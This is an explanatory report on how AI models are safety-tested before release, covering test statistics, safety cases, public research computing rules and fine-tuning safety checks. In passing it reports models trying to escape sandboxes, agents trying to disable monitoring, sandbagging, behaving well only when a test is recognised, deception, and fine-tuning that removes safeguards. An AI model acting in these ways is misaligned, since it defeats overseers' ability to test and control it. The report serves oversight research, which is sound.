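Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is acceptable depends on how people will use the model. It may be acceptable if a researcher reads every answer and the worst outcome is a wasted afternoon. If a model carries out a million tasks without supervision, the same rate would mean 10,000 failures.

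Small tests can easily miss failures at the rates that companies report. Anthropic disclosed that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox (a closed test environment) in 1.5 per cent of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. At that rate, a gate with 50 independent runs would have a 47 per cent chance of recording no attempts. With 300 runs, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent.

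A percentage also means little without the number of runs. Three attempts in 200 runs and 150 in 10,000 both come to 1.5 per cent. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.3 per cent in the first case, and from about 1.3 to 1.8 per cent in the second.

### Why trials on one model are seldom independent

All these calculations assume that each trial gives new information. But every trial uses the same weights, and testers often produce many prompts by changing a few words in a template. If the model handles the first version safely, it will probably handle the next nine safely too. The same people usually write the whole test, so a kind of attack that did not occur to them will be missing from all 300 trials. An automated grader that cannot recognise a certain kind of harm will pass it every time.

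Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios with ten variations each. If all ten variations always had the same outcome, the operator would really have 30 trials, and the compatible failure rate would rise from 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Usually the truth lies between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as follows:

effective trials = total trials ÷ [1 + (variations per scenario − 1) × correlation]

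With a correlation of 0.5 between variations, 300 trials provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the failure rate could still be over 5 per cent. An operator that wants to know more about a model should therefore add new scenarios, written by different people, before running more repetitions.

Repeated attempts also make a project more likely to pass by chance. Suppose a project has ten checkpoints, each with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, and may use any checkpoint that completes 300 trials without a failure. Each checkpoint has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the ten results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The rules for a gate should therefore specify in advance which checkpoint counts and how often a project may try again.

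### How tests miss dangerous behaviour

More trials do not help if the test measures the wrong thing. In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in practice. Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a model may answer the first question properly but give harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context.

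The number of attempts matters in the same way. If a model can complete a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts, it will score about 5 per cent on a test that allows one attempt per task. A person who can try 20 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has a 64 per cent chance of success. A test of what a determined user could achieve has to account for repeated attempts.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited use by employees of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and began monitoring each task from start to finish. It then restored limited access.

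This is direct evidence that a gate passed a model it should have flagged. OpenAI could quickly stop use of the model because its first users were few and internal. But the new tests came from failures that had already happened. Similarly, OpenAI checks its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to switch the monitoring off. Such tests are good at catching repeats of known failures but much less informative about unfamiliar ones.

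A model may also undermine a test by performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, testers who find sandbagging can either use a method that draws out the model's real ability or assume a cautious upper limit for it. The second option could stop a harmless model, but it removes the advantage of doing badly on purpose.

A related problem is that a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of ordinary sessions, recognises 90 per cent of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. Its failure rate under test is 0.1 per cent, so it has a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 independent tests without a failure. The same model would have a 5 per cent chance if it never recognised a test.

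OpenAI's September guidelines recommend measuring how often models recognise tests and setting a rate above which a model cannot progress further. The measurement depends partly on the model's written reasoning, which may mention that a situation looks like a test. If training rewards reasoning that looks good to a grader, the model may learn to leave such remarks out. The guidelines therefore recommend not showing automated graders any of the model's reasoning. A model may still recognise a test without writing it down, so a low score is weaker evidence that it rarely recognises tests than a high score is that it often does.

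### What AI safety cases lack

A safety case could in principle combine several kinds of weak evidence, so that a decision does not depend on one test. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. British nuclear engineers formally introduced the method in 1965, and companies now use it in industries including cars and health care.

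In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, decide how to reduce each one, and record why the remaining risk is acceptable. AI safety cases have mostly argued that a finished model is safe to release because tests did not reveal a problem.

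Feakins and colleagues compare this with an aircraft engine. Engineers test engines by firing birds at them, but an engine is safe mainly because of the decisions they made while designing it. For an AI model, comparable decisions might include leaving certain material out of the training data or rejecting a design whose reasoning people cannot follow.

Testing alone would not be enough to show that an aircraft meets aviation's safety target. Campos and colleagues cite the American rule that catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same approximation used for the 300 trials, a manufacturer would need three billion test hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on knowledge of how parts fail and on backups for when they do. AI developers have much less of that knowledge,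 so they rely more on tests that can support only modest claims.

One criticism is that a published outline bases its claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly on test results, without reasoning to connect the two. Feakins and colleagues also oppose splitting the work into separate documents, such as one for the first phase of training, because decisions in one phase affect the risks in another. They warn against "paper safety", where staff fill in a safety case like a form to justify a decision they have already made.

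OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this. They call for evidence during training and include staff objections and incident handling. However, they cover only one phase, and OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration. It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that developers did not foresee.

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 that the time for trial and error was over. CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports his criticism that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens safeguards when problems appear. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

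GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence for the spokesperson's reply, and the failures of the long-task model are evidence for Robinson's position. Robinson and OpenAI also disagree about who should have to prove what. In the older industries, an operator needs a convincing argument before it starts a reactor. If an AI developer cannot yet write one, Robinson's position implies that it should wait, whereas OpenAI's allows it to continue with the best documentation it can produce.

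*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that since 16 November OpenAI has had agreements with four outside organisations to examine its checkpoints, training data and monitoring alongside its safety cases. Outsiders can challenge weak arguments or find hazards that a safety case omits, but they cannot supply the theory of how models fail that would let safety cases rely less on testing.

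## What public research computers do in practice

Most of the gates described so far are rules that AI companies wrote for themselves. Public research computers face less commercial pressure, because governments pay for them and most of their users are scientists who aren't competing to bring a product to market. An operator could require a safety test as a condition of free computing time without much risk of losing users.

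The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States gives researchers free access to AI computing on machines that belong to universities, national laboratories and companies. The country published a detailed design for NAIRR before opening it, so readers can compare the plan with what followed.

### The American design of 2023

Congress asked for a plan in 2020, and a task force of 12 experts spent 18 months on it. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. Its covering letter describes the new infrastructure as a chance to "design in" standards for responsible research, and the plan calls for technical controls, policies and oversight from the start. The task force therefore accepted the case for building in controls early, at least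 for the harms it had in mind, mainly those to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

Under the plan, an independent organisation called the Operating Entity would allocate computing time, write the policies and set security standards, while universities, laboratories and companies would keep running their own machines. The Operating Entity could therefore adopt an evaluation gate as a rule, but each provider would have to enforce it in its own scheduler.

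Applicants would face stricter review the more computing they asked for. To get about $1,000 worth, enough for a class of students for one term, they would fill in a simple form, and staff would answer within two weeks. A large research project would need a full proposal, and expert panels would review these proposals every quarter. Federal agencies could also give computing time directly to researchers they fund. Reviewing larger requests more strictly is a sensible way to protect a scarce budget, but the size of a request is a poor guide to how dangerous the work is, as it is on commercial clouds.

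The NAIRR Task Force also planned two security tiers. NAIRR-Open would be easy to use and suit open science and teaching, while NAIRR-Secure would hold sensitive material such as health records and confidential government data. The tier would depend on the data, so a team training on public data would have had no reason to leave NAIRR-Open, whatever its model could do. Under the CFG proposal for a European laboratory, a model would instead move to the higher tier when it passed a risk threshold.

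For safeguards, the plan relies on the Five Safes, a framework for giving researchers access to sensitive data:

- **Safe projects:** somebody reviews and approves the research.
- **Safe people:** users sign security agreements and complete training, and the operator monitors their access.
- **Safe settings:** a central platform applies the security rules.
- **Safe data:** the operator protects the data against leaks and against attempts to identify the people in it.
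- **Safe outputs:** the operator controls and checks whatever leaves, to prevent unauthorised disclosure.

The last of these is the closest to an evaluation gate because it puts a check at the point of export, but the check is for leaks. For a model trained on hospital records, the reviewers would want to know whether anyone could extract a patient's details from it. They could answer this thoroughly without learning whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

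An Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight people would provide ethical oversight. Its members would include experts in ethics and civil rights and representatives of users, advocacy groups and government. The board would help write the criteria for judging proposals, evaluate how projects used their computing time, advise on AI risks and deal with complaints. It would report to the Operating Entity's management, so it could advise against a project but not stop one. Under the plan, each board should meet at least twice a year. A training run as long as the largest Apertus run, about three months, could start and finish between two meetings, so staff would have to make any decision about a checkpoint.

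The NAIRR Task Force proposed in its plan that providers measure chip use and energy at the level of individual components to save electricity. Researchers have since used readings of this kind to distinguish training from other work. A provider that installed the meters for environmental reasons would therefore already have much of the equipment for workload classification.

### How the pilot chooses its projects

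The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, launched a pilot with 14 other federal agencies in January 2024. In September 2026, NSF counted over 800 research projects and more than 25 private-sector partners, including non-profits.

A university group that wants to train a model applies through a website. Everyone on the team must work through an eligible organisation that is physically based in the United States, though most machines are open to foreign citizens. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, set out what happens next:

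1. The group submits a proposal of up to three pages, covering its scientific goal, the computing it needs, the support it needs and the experience of its members.
2. At least two reviewers read the proposal, in rounds held about once a month.
3. A committee with a representative from every provider matches successful projects to machines, and may reduce the amount requested.
4. The group hears the result within three months and gets access one to three weeks later.
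5. The project leader sends in progress reports and a final report.

Reviewers apply six criteria: whether the project fits the pilot's focus areas, whether the team is ready to start, whether the method is feasible, whether the project needs these particular resources, whether the team has relevant experience, and whether it has justified its estimate of the GPU hours required. The slides include the instruction to "show your math" for this estimate. None of the criteria concerns what the trained model might be able to do.

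The proposal must mention legal restrictions, such as those on export-controlled code or personal health information. This gives providers some warning about sensitive material, but it relies on the applicant's disclosure and covers only what goes into the project.

The criteria in the NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals were much the same, and neither document requires projects to test a model before release. Some projects may still have to, since each provider has its own terms and a university may have its own review committee. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which offer access to their models through the pilot, can also apply their usual rules to that access.

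The omission may be defensible partly because the projects are small. One of the example applications that Michael and Middelkoop call excellent is for 50,000 GPU hours, plus time on a second kind of chip. That is less than 1 per cent of the GPU hours used in the largest Apertus run. Even if all 50,000 hours were on H100s running at 34 per cent of peak speed, the project would perform about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/165 of the European threshold for systemic risk.

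The size of the machines also limits projects. Vista in Texas, the largest federally supported system on the list with chips of the H100's generation, had 608 of them. A project that needed six million GPU hours would occupy all of Vista for about 411 days, but the pilot expects projects to finish within 12 months.

These figures make it unlikely that anyone will train one of the world's most capable models on the pilot's machines. They are much weaker evidence against someone training a small specialised model, or adapting an existing open model, which takes far less computing than training the original. For such projects, the subject is a better guide than the size to whether safety testing is needed. NSF could add a question to the three-page form asking which dangerous abilities the model might gain and how the team will test for them, which a climate project could answer in one line.

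### Openness without a test

The pilot's publication rules make a missing test matter more. Project results must be open, and according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, teams should make everything a project produces publicly available as far as possible. For a trained model, that can mean letting anyone download the weights. Nobody can recall the weights after that, so the last chance to test the model is before publication.

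Openness also has a safety benefit, because outside researchers can examine a published model and report problems, though only once it is in circulation. A rule could keep this benefit and reduce the risk by asking for test results along with the weights and letting a team withhold a model that did badly on the tests.

The reports that the NAIRR Pilot already collects are too short for this purpose. Projects in its first call were asked for about two paragraphs after one month, about two more after three months, and a three-page final report. Adding a table of test scores to the final report would take little work, but a report that arrives after publication records the scores too late for them to be a condition of publishing.

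The pilot included safety as a subject of research from the start. The first call favoured work on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including ways to test models, explain them and protect them from attack. Columbia's later page lists AI safety research as one of several focus areas. The list that Michael and Middelkoop presented in September 2025 instead includes "interpretability, security and trust", alongside areas such as automation and open-source tools.

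A preference for safety research affects who gets computing time, but it does not change what projects are required to do. A team studying attacks on models could score well under the first call and then publish its own model without testing it.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, goes further and offers free time on its cluster only to researchers who work on reducing risks from AI. This condition screens out most unrelated work at admission, and a small operator with one mission can judge proposals closely. But a project's safety purpose is weak evidence that a particular model it produces is safe. Researchers who study deception or hacking sometimes deliberately train models to do these things so they can test defences against them. A cluster for safety research may therefore need checks on saved models more than one that mainly serves astronomers.

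### Logs and the power to end access

After reviewers approve a project, somebody still has to deal with it if it goes wrong. Some of the pilot's machines also belong to ACCESS, NSF's programme for sharing research computers. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) applies to allocations made through that programme. A NAIRR project on the same machine may have different terms, but the policy is a good example of what American research centres ask of their users.

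Users must accept the policy when they register and again every 12 months. They agree that ACCESS may use logged information for accounting, monitoring and security. They may use the machines only for work that fits the goals of their approved project, and they must not try to bypass any security control. The project leader vouches for everyone on the team and must remove people who no longer belong on it.

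The project leader, the centre that runs the machine and the organisation that granted access can each suspend or end a user's access. This legal power is broad. If a centre discovered that a project approved for protein research was training a system for hacking, it could act at once because the work no longer matched the approved goals. However, the policy does not include any event that would prompt the centre to investigate, such as a failed safety test or a checkpoint due for review.

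One clause in the policy could apply to AI agents, although the policy was not written with them in mind. Users may not let automated processes use their accounts unless they started those processes themselves. This allows a researcher to launch an agent, but if the agent then launches other programs or passes its credentials to another agent, it is less clear who started what. The ban on evading security controls would still apply to the researcher, but a rule that a person accepts once a year does not stop an agent that tries to evade those controls. For that, the centre needs limits in the network and the scheduler.

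### The new operations centre

On 1 September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, puts the award at $35 million over five years, an average of $7 million a year. The 2023 plan had set aside $55–65 million a year for the Operating Entity.

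The two sums pay for different things. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids to run the centre, describes the centre's work as coordinating the providers, building a single website for applications, training and helping users, and setting security requirements for users, partners and machines. Separate teams were to keep managing applications and user support at first. The call rules out spending the money on research, on computers for users' projects, or on competitions to select new resources.

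The description of that work does not mention an ethics board or tests of trained models. NSF asks for leaders with experience in cybersecurity and research security, which mainly concern intruders, theft and improper foreign influence. It suggests judging success by measures such as the number of users, patents, new companies and conference papers. NSF may separately create an advisory board for the whole programme, so an ethics board could still be set up outside the centre.

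The centre must give NSF an execution plan after three months and a plan for handling applications and user support after a year. NSF reviews its performance after two years. The one-year plan is the obvious place to introduce a test, because the centre will be redesigning the application process anyway. By then, however, the pilot will have been running for well over three years, and hundreds of teams will be used to applying without a test.

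NAIRR's legal position is also unsettled. Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. But MeriTalk notes that senators reintroduced a bill to formally establish NAIRR. A law could give safety duties a firmer basis than an agreement between NSF and one university, which the two can revise together.

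The following table compares the 2023 plan with the later arrangements and with the ACCESS policy. "Not found" means that the item does not appear in the documents describing an arrangement. The item may still exist, since a provider or university may have its own rules.

| | 2023 design | Pilot | Operations centre | ACCESS policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Mainly American academics, non-profits, federal agencies and small firms with federal research grants | Researchers and teachers at eligible organisations in the US | Serves US researchers and educators | Researchers and teachers with open projects |
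| Who reviews | Agencies, staff or expert panels, depending on the route and size | At least two reviewers, then a committee of providers | Must propose its own process within a year | The project leader vets the team |
| What the operator records | Users' access, chip use and energy | Resource use and progress reports | Usage statistics and performance measures | Registration details and logs for accounting, monitoring and security |
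| Test of a trained model before release | Outputs checked for unauthorised disclosure | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Ethics board | Yes, advisory | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| What becomes public | Teams, data, methods and planned results | Leader, title, summary and allocated resources; results must be open | Project summaries and usage statistics | Research intended for publication |

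The parts of the 2023 design that help people get computing time and share their results have survived best. Its secure tier has also made some progress. The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health have been leading a pilot of NAIRR-Secure, which is collecting examples of protected environments and working out requirements for a permanent version. Like the original tier, it is for research on sensitive data.

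### Europe, Britain and California

The European Union has selected 19 AI Factories, which are public supercomputers with support services, to serve researchers, small companies, start-ups and the public sector. Business users such as start-ups can go to a commercial cloud if they dislike the conditions, a difficulty that NAIRR mostly avoids.

*Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, examined applied AI start-ups in Poland. The researchers interviewed one organisation that will host an AI Factory, four industry associations and research bodies, and five start-ups: three in health care, one in space technology and one in defence. Neither of Poland's two AI Factories was open yet, so interviewees could describe only what they expected from them, not their experience of using them.

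The start-ups liked the idea of free computing, provided that it came quickly and with little paperwork, protected their data and intellectual property, and let them move easily to a commercial cloud. An evaluation gate adds paperwork and may add delay. A company that guards its intellectual property will not want the operator to open its model, and if it can move easily between providers, it can leave when the tests are a burden. An operator could partly address these concerns by using a signed proof that a test took place, of the kind Schnabl and colleagues built, or by letting the company run a standard test itself and checking a sample of the results.

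Interface also gives a reason to settle such questions soon. Operators were still deciding on access, services and pricing, and the researchers expected changes to be easiest before those routines became entrenched. They were concerned with making the factories useful to business, but the same reasoning applies to safety rules. Their informed expectation supports the case for early design about as strongly as Guo and colleagues' professional advice does.

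The present factories are meant mainly for mid-sized models. The EU is also planning much larger "gigafactories" for the most advanced ones. Reports of their size vary, but a recent one describes four sites with about 75,000 GPUs each and three with about 100,000. If the GPUs were no faster than H100s and ran at 34 per cent of peak speed, a site with 100,000 of them would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three and a half days. Nearly any long training run using most of the chips there would count as a systemic risk under European law. The rules for admitting projects therefore matter far more at such a site than on a cluster that would take a year to reach the threshold.

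Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a government body that evaluates advanced models. It shares the Isambard-AI computer with teams that build models. This access gives it no role in other teams' projects, and the separate accounts that protect each project would also keep it from reading their checkpoints. But an operator that wanted to introduce a gate could ask the institute's experienced evaluators to write a standard test or to examine the few projects with a worrying subject.

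California is at an earlier stage. Its Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, set up a consortium to design a public cluster called CalCompute and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. Under the law, the cluster is meant to advance AI that is safe, ethical, fair and sustainable. NAIRR shows that broad aims like these do not lead to tests by themselves. The consortium could specify in the first access rules what triggers a test, what the test is and who decides, before the cluster has any tenants whom new requirements would disrupt.

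### BLOOM and Apertus

Two large public projects show how researchers have handled safety when training a language model on a shared public machine. The first was BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that more than a thousand volunteers in the BigScience collaboration created on the French supercomputer Jean Zay in 2022. Training took about three and a half months. BigScience let anyone download the model under a licence that forbids specific harmful uses.

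A licence takes effect after a model is exported. It gives the model's creators grounds to complain about a company that breaks the terms, but a person who means harm can ignore it, and the creators may never find out. By 2025, the Apertus team on Alps had moved much of its effort to an earlier stage, the training data.

The team trained its larger model, with 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens of text. According to the Apertus technical report, the team used only openly available data and applied several rules before training:

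- It removed pages from websites whose owners had told AI crawlers to stay away. It applied these opt-outs retroactively, so a page collected years earlier also had to go if its owner had since objected.
- It filtered out material whose licence did not allow such use.
- It filtered toxic text and personal information.

The Apertus team also applied a rule during training to limit memorisation. A language model normally learns by predicting every token in a text, and it may memorise a passage that appears often enough. The team used a method called the Goldfish objective, in which the training software leaves some tokens out when it calculates the model's prediction error. It picks them by a fixed rule based on the preceding words, so the same passage has the same gaps each time it appears. If the rule skipped one token in 50, a 500-token passage would have about ten tokens that the model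 was not trained to predict. The model could still guess some of them, but it would be much less likely to reproduce the whole passage word for word.

To check whether this method worked, the team planted passages from old books in the training data, repeating some more often than others, and later tested whether the model could recite them. This test was cleaner than most safety measures allow, because the team knew exactly what it had planted and how often. The method strongly reduced recitation without an evident loss of ability on other tasks.

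Before release, the team tested Apertus on standard benchmarks for toxic language, social bias and responses to harmful requests. People can use the scores to compare it with other models, but the scores are not a condition for release unless a pass mark is set in advance.

The law explains part of the difference in effort. The team designed Apertus to respect Swiss data protection and copyright law and the transparency duties of the EU's AI Act. The Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but it requires tests against misuse only for models that pose a systemic risk.

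Apertus falls below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass:

6 × 70 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This implies that the chips averaged about 30 per cent of peak speed. At 34 per cent, six million GPU hours would give a little more, 7.3 × 10²⁴. On either estimate, European law required the team to account for its data but not to test for dangerous abilities, though the team ran its safety benchmarks anyway.

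The Apertus team built these controls into its own data filters and training code, not into the Alps platform, so they covered no other job on Alps. The controls were the careful work of researchers who had made compliance one of their project's purposes. The team's scripts and training code are public, so the next group that trains a model on Alps can choose to apply the same rules with much less work.

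## What commercial training services check and what governments have required

Customers of some managed training services, unlike the next team on Alps, have no choice about safeguards, because the operator tests every model before anyone can use it. The customer sends in examples, the operator's software adjusts an existing model to fit them in a process called fine-tuning, and the customer uses the adapted model over the internet. Fine-tuning needs so little computing that thresholds based on the size of a training run would miss almost all of it.

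### One fine-tuning job on OpenAI or Azure

Suppose an insurance company wants a model that answers policyholders' letters in the company's style. It collects a few hundred old letters with good replies. It can use them to train the model through OpenAI, which accepts as few as ten examples, or through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which also offers OpenAI's models.

Microsoft learns little about what a model is for when it admits a customer to its fine-tuning service. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a customer needs an Azure subscription, a project and a suitable role. Ordinary users may train a model, but only someone with an owner's role may deploy it (put it into use). This can stop a junior employee from releasing a model alone, though the customer decides who gets which role. OpenAI has turned away organisations new to fine-tuning since May 2026 because it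 is closing the service, not to vet them.

Next, the operator screens the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic scan for four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the scan finds material above a set severity level, the job fails before training starts. The customer learns which categories caused the failure and pays nothing. Complaints on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that OpenAI also screens files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that OpenAI refused a dataset as an "unsafe training file" although its own moderation tool had flagged none of it.

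When training ends, the operator tests the adapted model. Microsoft simulates conversations with it and looks for harmful replies in the same four categories. In its safety evaluations, Microsoft calls the result a defect rate:

defect rate = test cases above the severity threshold ÷ all test cases

If 20 out of 1,000 replies were too severe, the defect rate would be 2 per cent. Microsoft blocks a model whose rate is above an acceptable level.

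OpenAI tests for more kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold:

| Subject | Categories |
|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | Hate; hate with threats; harassment with threats |
| Violence and self-harm | Violence; intent to self-harm; instructions for self-harm |
| Sexual content | Sexual content; sexual content involving minors |
| Crime and ideology | Advice on illicit acts; propaganda |
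| Data and advice | Sensitive data; highly sensitive data; advice that breaks OpenAI's policies |

Both lists mainly cover text that a model should not write. Neither has a separate category for help with biological weapons or hacking, although OpenAI's category for illicit acts could include some of it. Neither list covers deception or acting without permission, the faults that led OpenAI to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra.

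If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft does the same and does not charge for the training. The block works because the customer never receives the weights of an OpenAI model and can reach it only through the operator's machines. If a customer pauses a training job, Microsoft also withholds a usable checkpoint until the safety tests are complete.

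### Hidden pass marks and wrong refusals

Neither company publishes its pass marks in these guides. Keeping them secret makes it harder for a customer to train a model that only just passes, but outsiders can't judge how strict the checks are without knowing both the pass marks and the number of questions in each test.

Testing many categories also creates a risk of false alarms. If a harmless model had a 1 per cent chance of failing each of OpenAI's 13 categories, and the results were independent, it would have a 12 per cent chance of failing at least one.

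Customers have reported refusals they could not explain. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a customer retrained a model with the same data and settings as one that had passed, and the new model failed. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. We can't tell from one post how common the problem was, but it illustrates a drawback of built-in controls. A fault in the platform's test can affect every customer at once, and customers cannot fix it.

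Some legitimate projects also need harmful text. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, writes that Microsoft had approved her organisation to change the content filters on its deployed models, but its training job still failed because the data contained violence that the organisation needed for a classifier. Microsoft's thresholds for fine-tuning are fixed, and approval to change the filters on deployed models does not affect them. A research cluster would often have this problem, since people who build defences against harmful content have to train on examples of it. Its operator would need a way to grant exceptions and record who approved them.

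Microsoft stores only the verdict of its tests, "deployable" or "not deployable", and does not store the training data in connection with the tests. This protects the customer's privacy. But if an approved model later caused harm, an investigator could not tell from the verdict whether the model had passed easily or narrowly.

### Why operators test the model as well as the data

Even if the insurance company's letters contain nothing harmful, the adapted model could be less safe than the original. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues demonstrated this in their 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They adapted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 with ordinary question-and-answer datasets. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after adapting it, and had GPT-4 grade the answers.

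After further training on one popular collection of examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers rose from about 5 per cent to just over 30 per cent, and Llama 2's rose from under 1 per cent to about 16 per cent. A likely reason is that a model learns late in its training to refuse harmful requests, and further training on examples in which it always helps can weaken that habit, even if every example is harmless.

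In the same study, models trained on openly harmful examples became more willing to help with harmful tasks that did not appear in those examples. Stanford HAI, a university institute, concludes in a policy brief on the work that this training broadly removed safeguards instead of teaching particular new faults. A test limited to the subjects in the training data could therefore miss the damage.

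In 2024 the security company Robust Intelligence found a similar effect in three versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained on texts about medicine, finance and law. The adapted models were more than three times as likely as the original to follow instructions designed to get round its safeguards, and more than 22 times as likely to produce a harmful answer. The second figure is so large partly because the original model gave few harmful answers. For example, a rise from 0.5 to 11 per cent would be a 22-fold increase.

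Both experiments used models that are now old, so their percentages are a poor guide to how much a current model would change. More recently, Microsoft (2026) warned that even small amounts of data can shift a model's safety behaviour during fine-tuning, but its researchers were trying to remove safeguards, so their work does not replicate the finding about harmless data. The studies give an operator good reason to test each adapted model, though they are a weak basis for predicting how many would fail.

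Screening can also be evaded. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a dataset and the model fine-tuned on it may both appear harmless when an operator checks them.

A shared research cluster faces the same problem whenever a team starts from an open model. The original developer's safety results apply to the weights it released, and they stop being good evidence once the team trains the model further. The cluster's operator could require a short safety test after any fine-tuning.

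### Tinker and models that customers can take away

Tinker, a managed service from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives customers more control. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that a customer writes a simple program as if it would run on one processor, and Tinker runs the training across several graphics cards. The service can save checkpoints and lets the customer send test questions to a model during training. An operator could use the same function to run its own safety questions at every checkpoint.

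Tinker began as a private test in 2025, when Thinking Machines Lab approved users from a waiting list. BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* suggested that this vetting could help prevent misuse. Tinker became generally available on 12 December 2025, which ended any protection the waiting list had provided.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) put most of the responsibility on the customer. Customers must ensure their data is lawful and suitable, and must follow the company's rules on acceptable use. The company may monitor their work, by software or by hand, but does not have to. It may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules or poses a security risk.

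The terms do not mention any test that an adapted model must pass. The company may run checks that the terms do not describe, but customers could not rely on them and outsiders could not assess them.

The larger difference is that Tinker's customers can download the weights of some open models after adapting them. A customer can then run the model on its own hardware, where a later suspension does not affect it. To make its check as strong as OpenAI's, the company would have to withhold the weights until testing was complete, because a test required only before deployment on Tinker would miss models that customers run elsewhere.

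Thinking Machines Lab treats its own models differently. Under the January terms, customers could not download these models' weights without the company's written agreement. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), updated on 15 July, sets conditions for people who obtain weights from the company, for any modified versions they make, and for people who use the models through Tinker. Like BLOOM's licence, the policy relies on users to comply.

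Tinker may also run on another company's cluster, as OpenAI's research cluster runs on Azure. According to Tinker's terms, other companies may supply some or all of the infrastructure.

### The services at the end of 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. It says it stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. They can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model, which for GPT-4.1 will be on 14 January 2027.

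Azure's service will last longer. Under the schedule Microsoft had published by June 2026, existing customers can train versions of GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027 and use them until October 2027. New customers can do so only until the original model's retirement in October 2026.

| | OpenAI | Azure, for OpenAI's models | Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start a job in December 2026 | Active existing customers | Existing customers, for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | Generally available since December 2025 |
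| Screening of data | Yes, according to customers | Four categories | The company may review it |
| Test of the adapted model | 13 categories | Four categories | None in the terms |
| Response to a problem | Blocks the model | Blocks the model, without charge | May suspend the customer |
| Download of weights | No | No | Yes, for certain open models |

When OpenAI stops accepting fine-tuning jobs, its compulsory safety test will end too. Some customers may find that a newer model with careful instructions is good enough. Others may fine-tune an open model on rented machines or on a service that doesn't require a safety test. Even a strict test on one company's service therefore does little to control fine-tuning in general.

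Microsoft has also begun to offer open models for fine-tuning, including versions of Llama and Qwen, but it names only OpenAI's models when describing its safety tests. Extending the tests to every model on the platform would make them closer to a built-in control, because customers could no longer avoid them by choosing a different starting model.

### What a cloud company checks on bare machines

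If the insurance company rents machines instead, it can download an open model, train it on the letters and copy the result to its own office. It never has to submit the letters or the model for approval.

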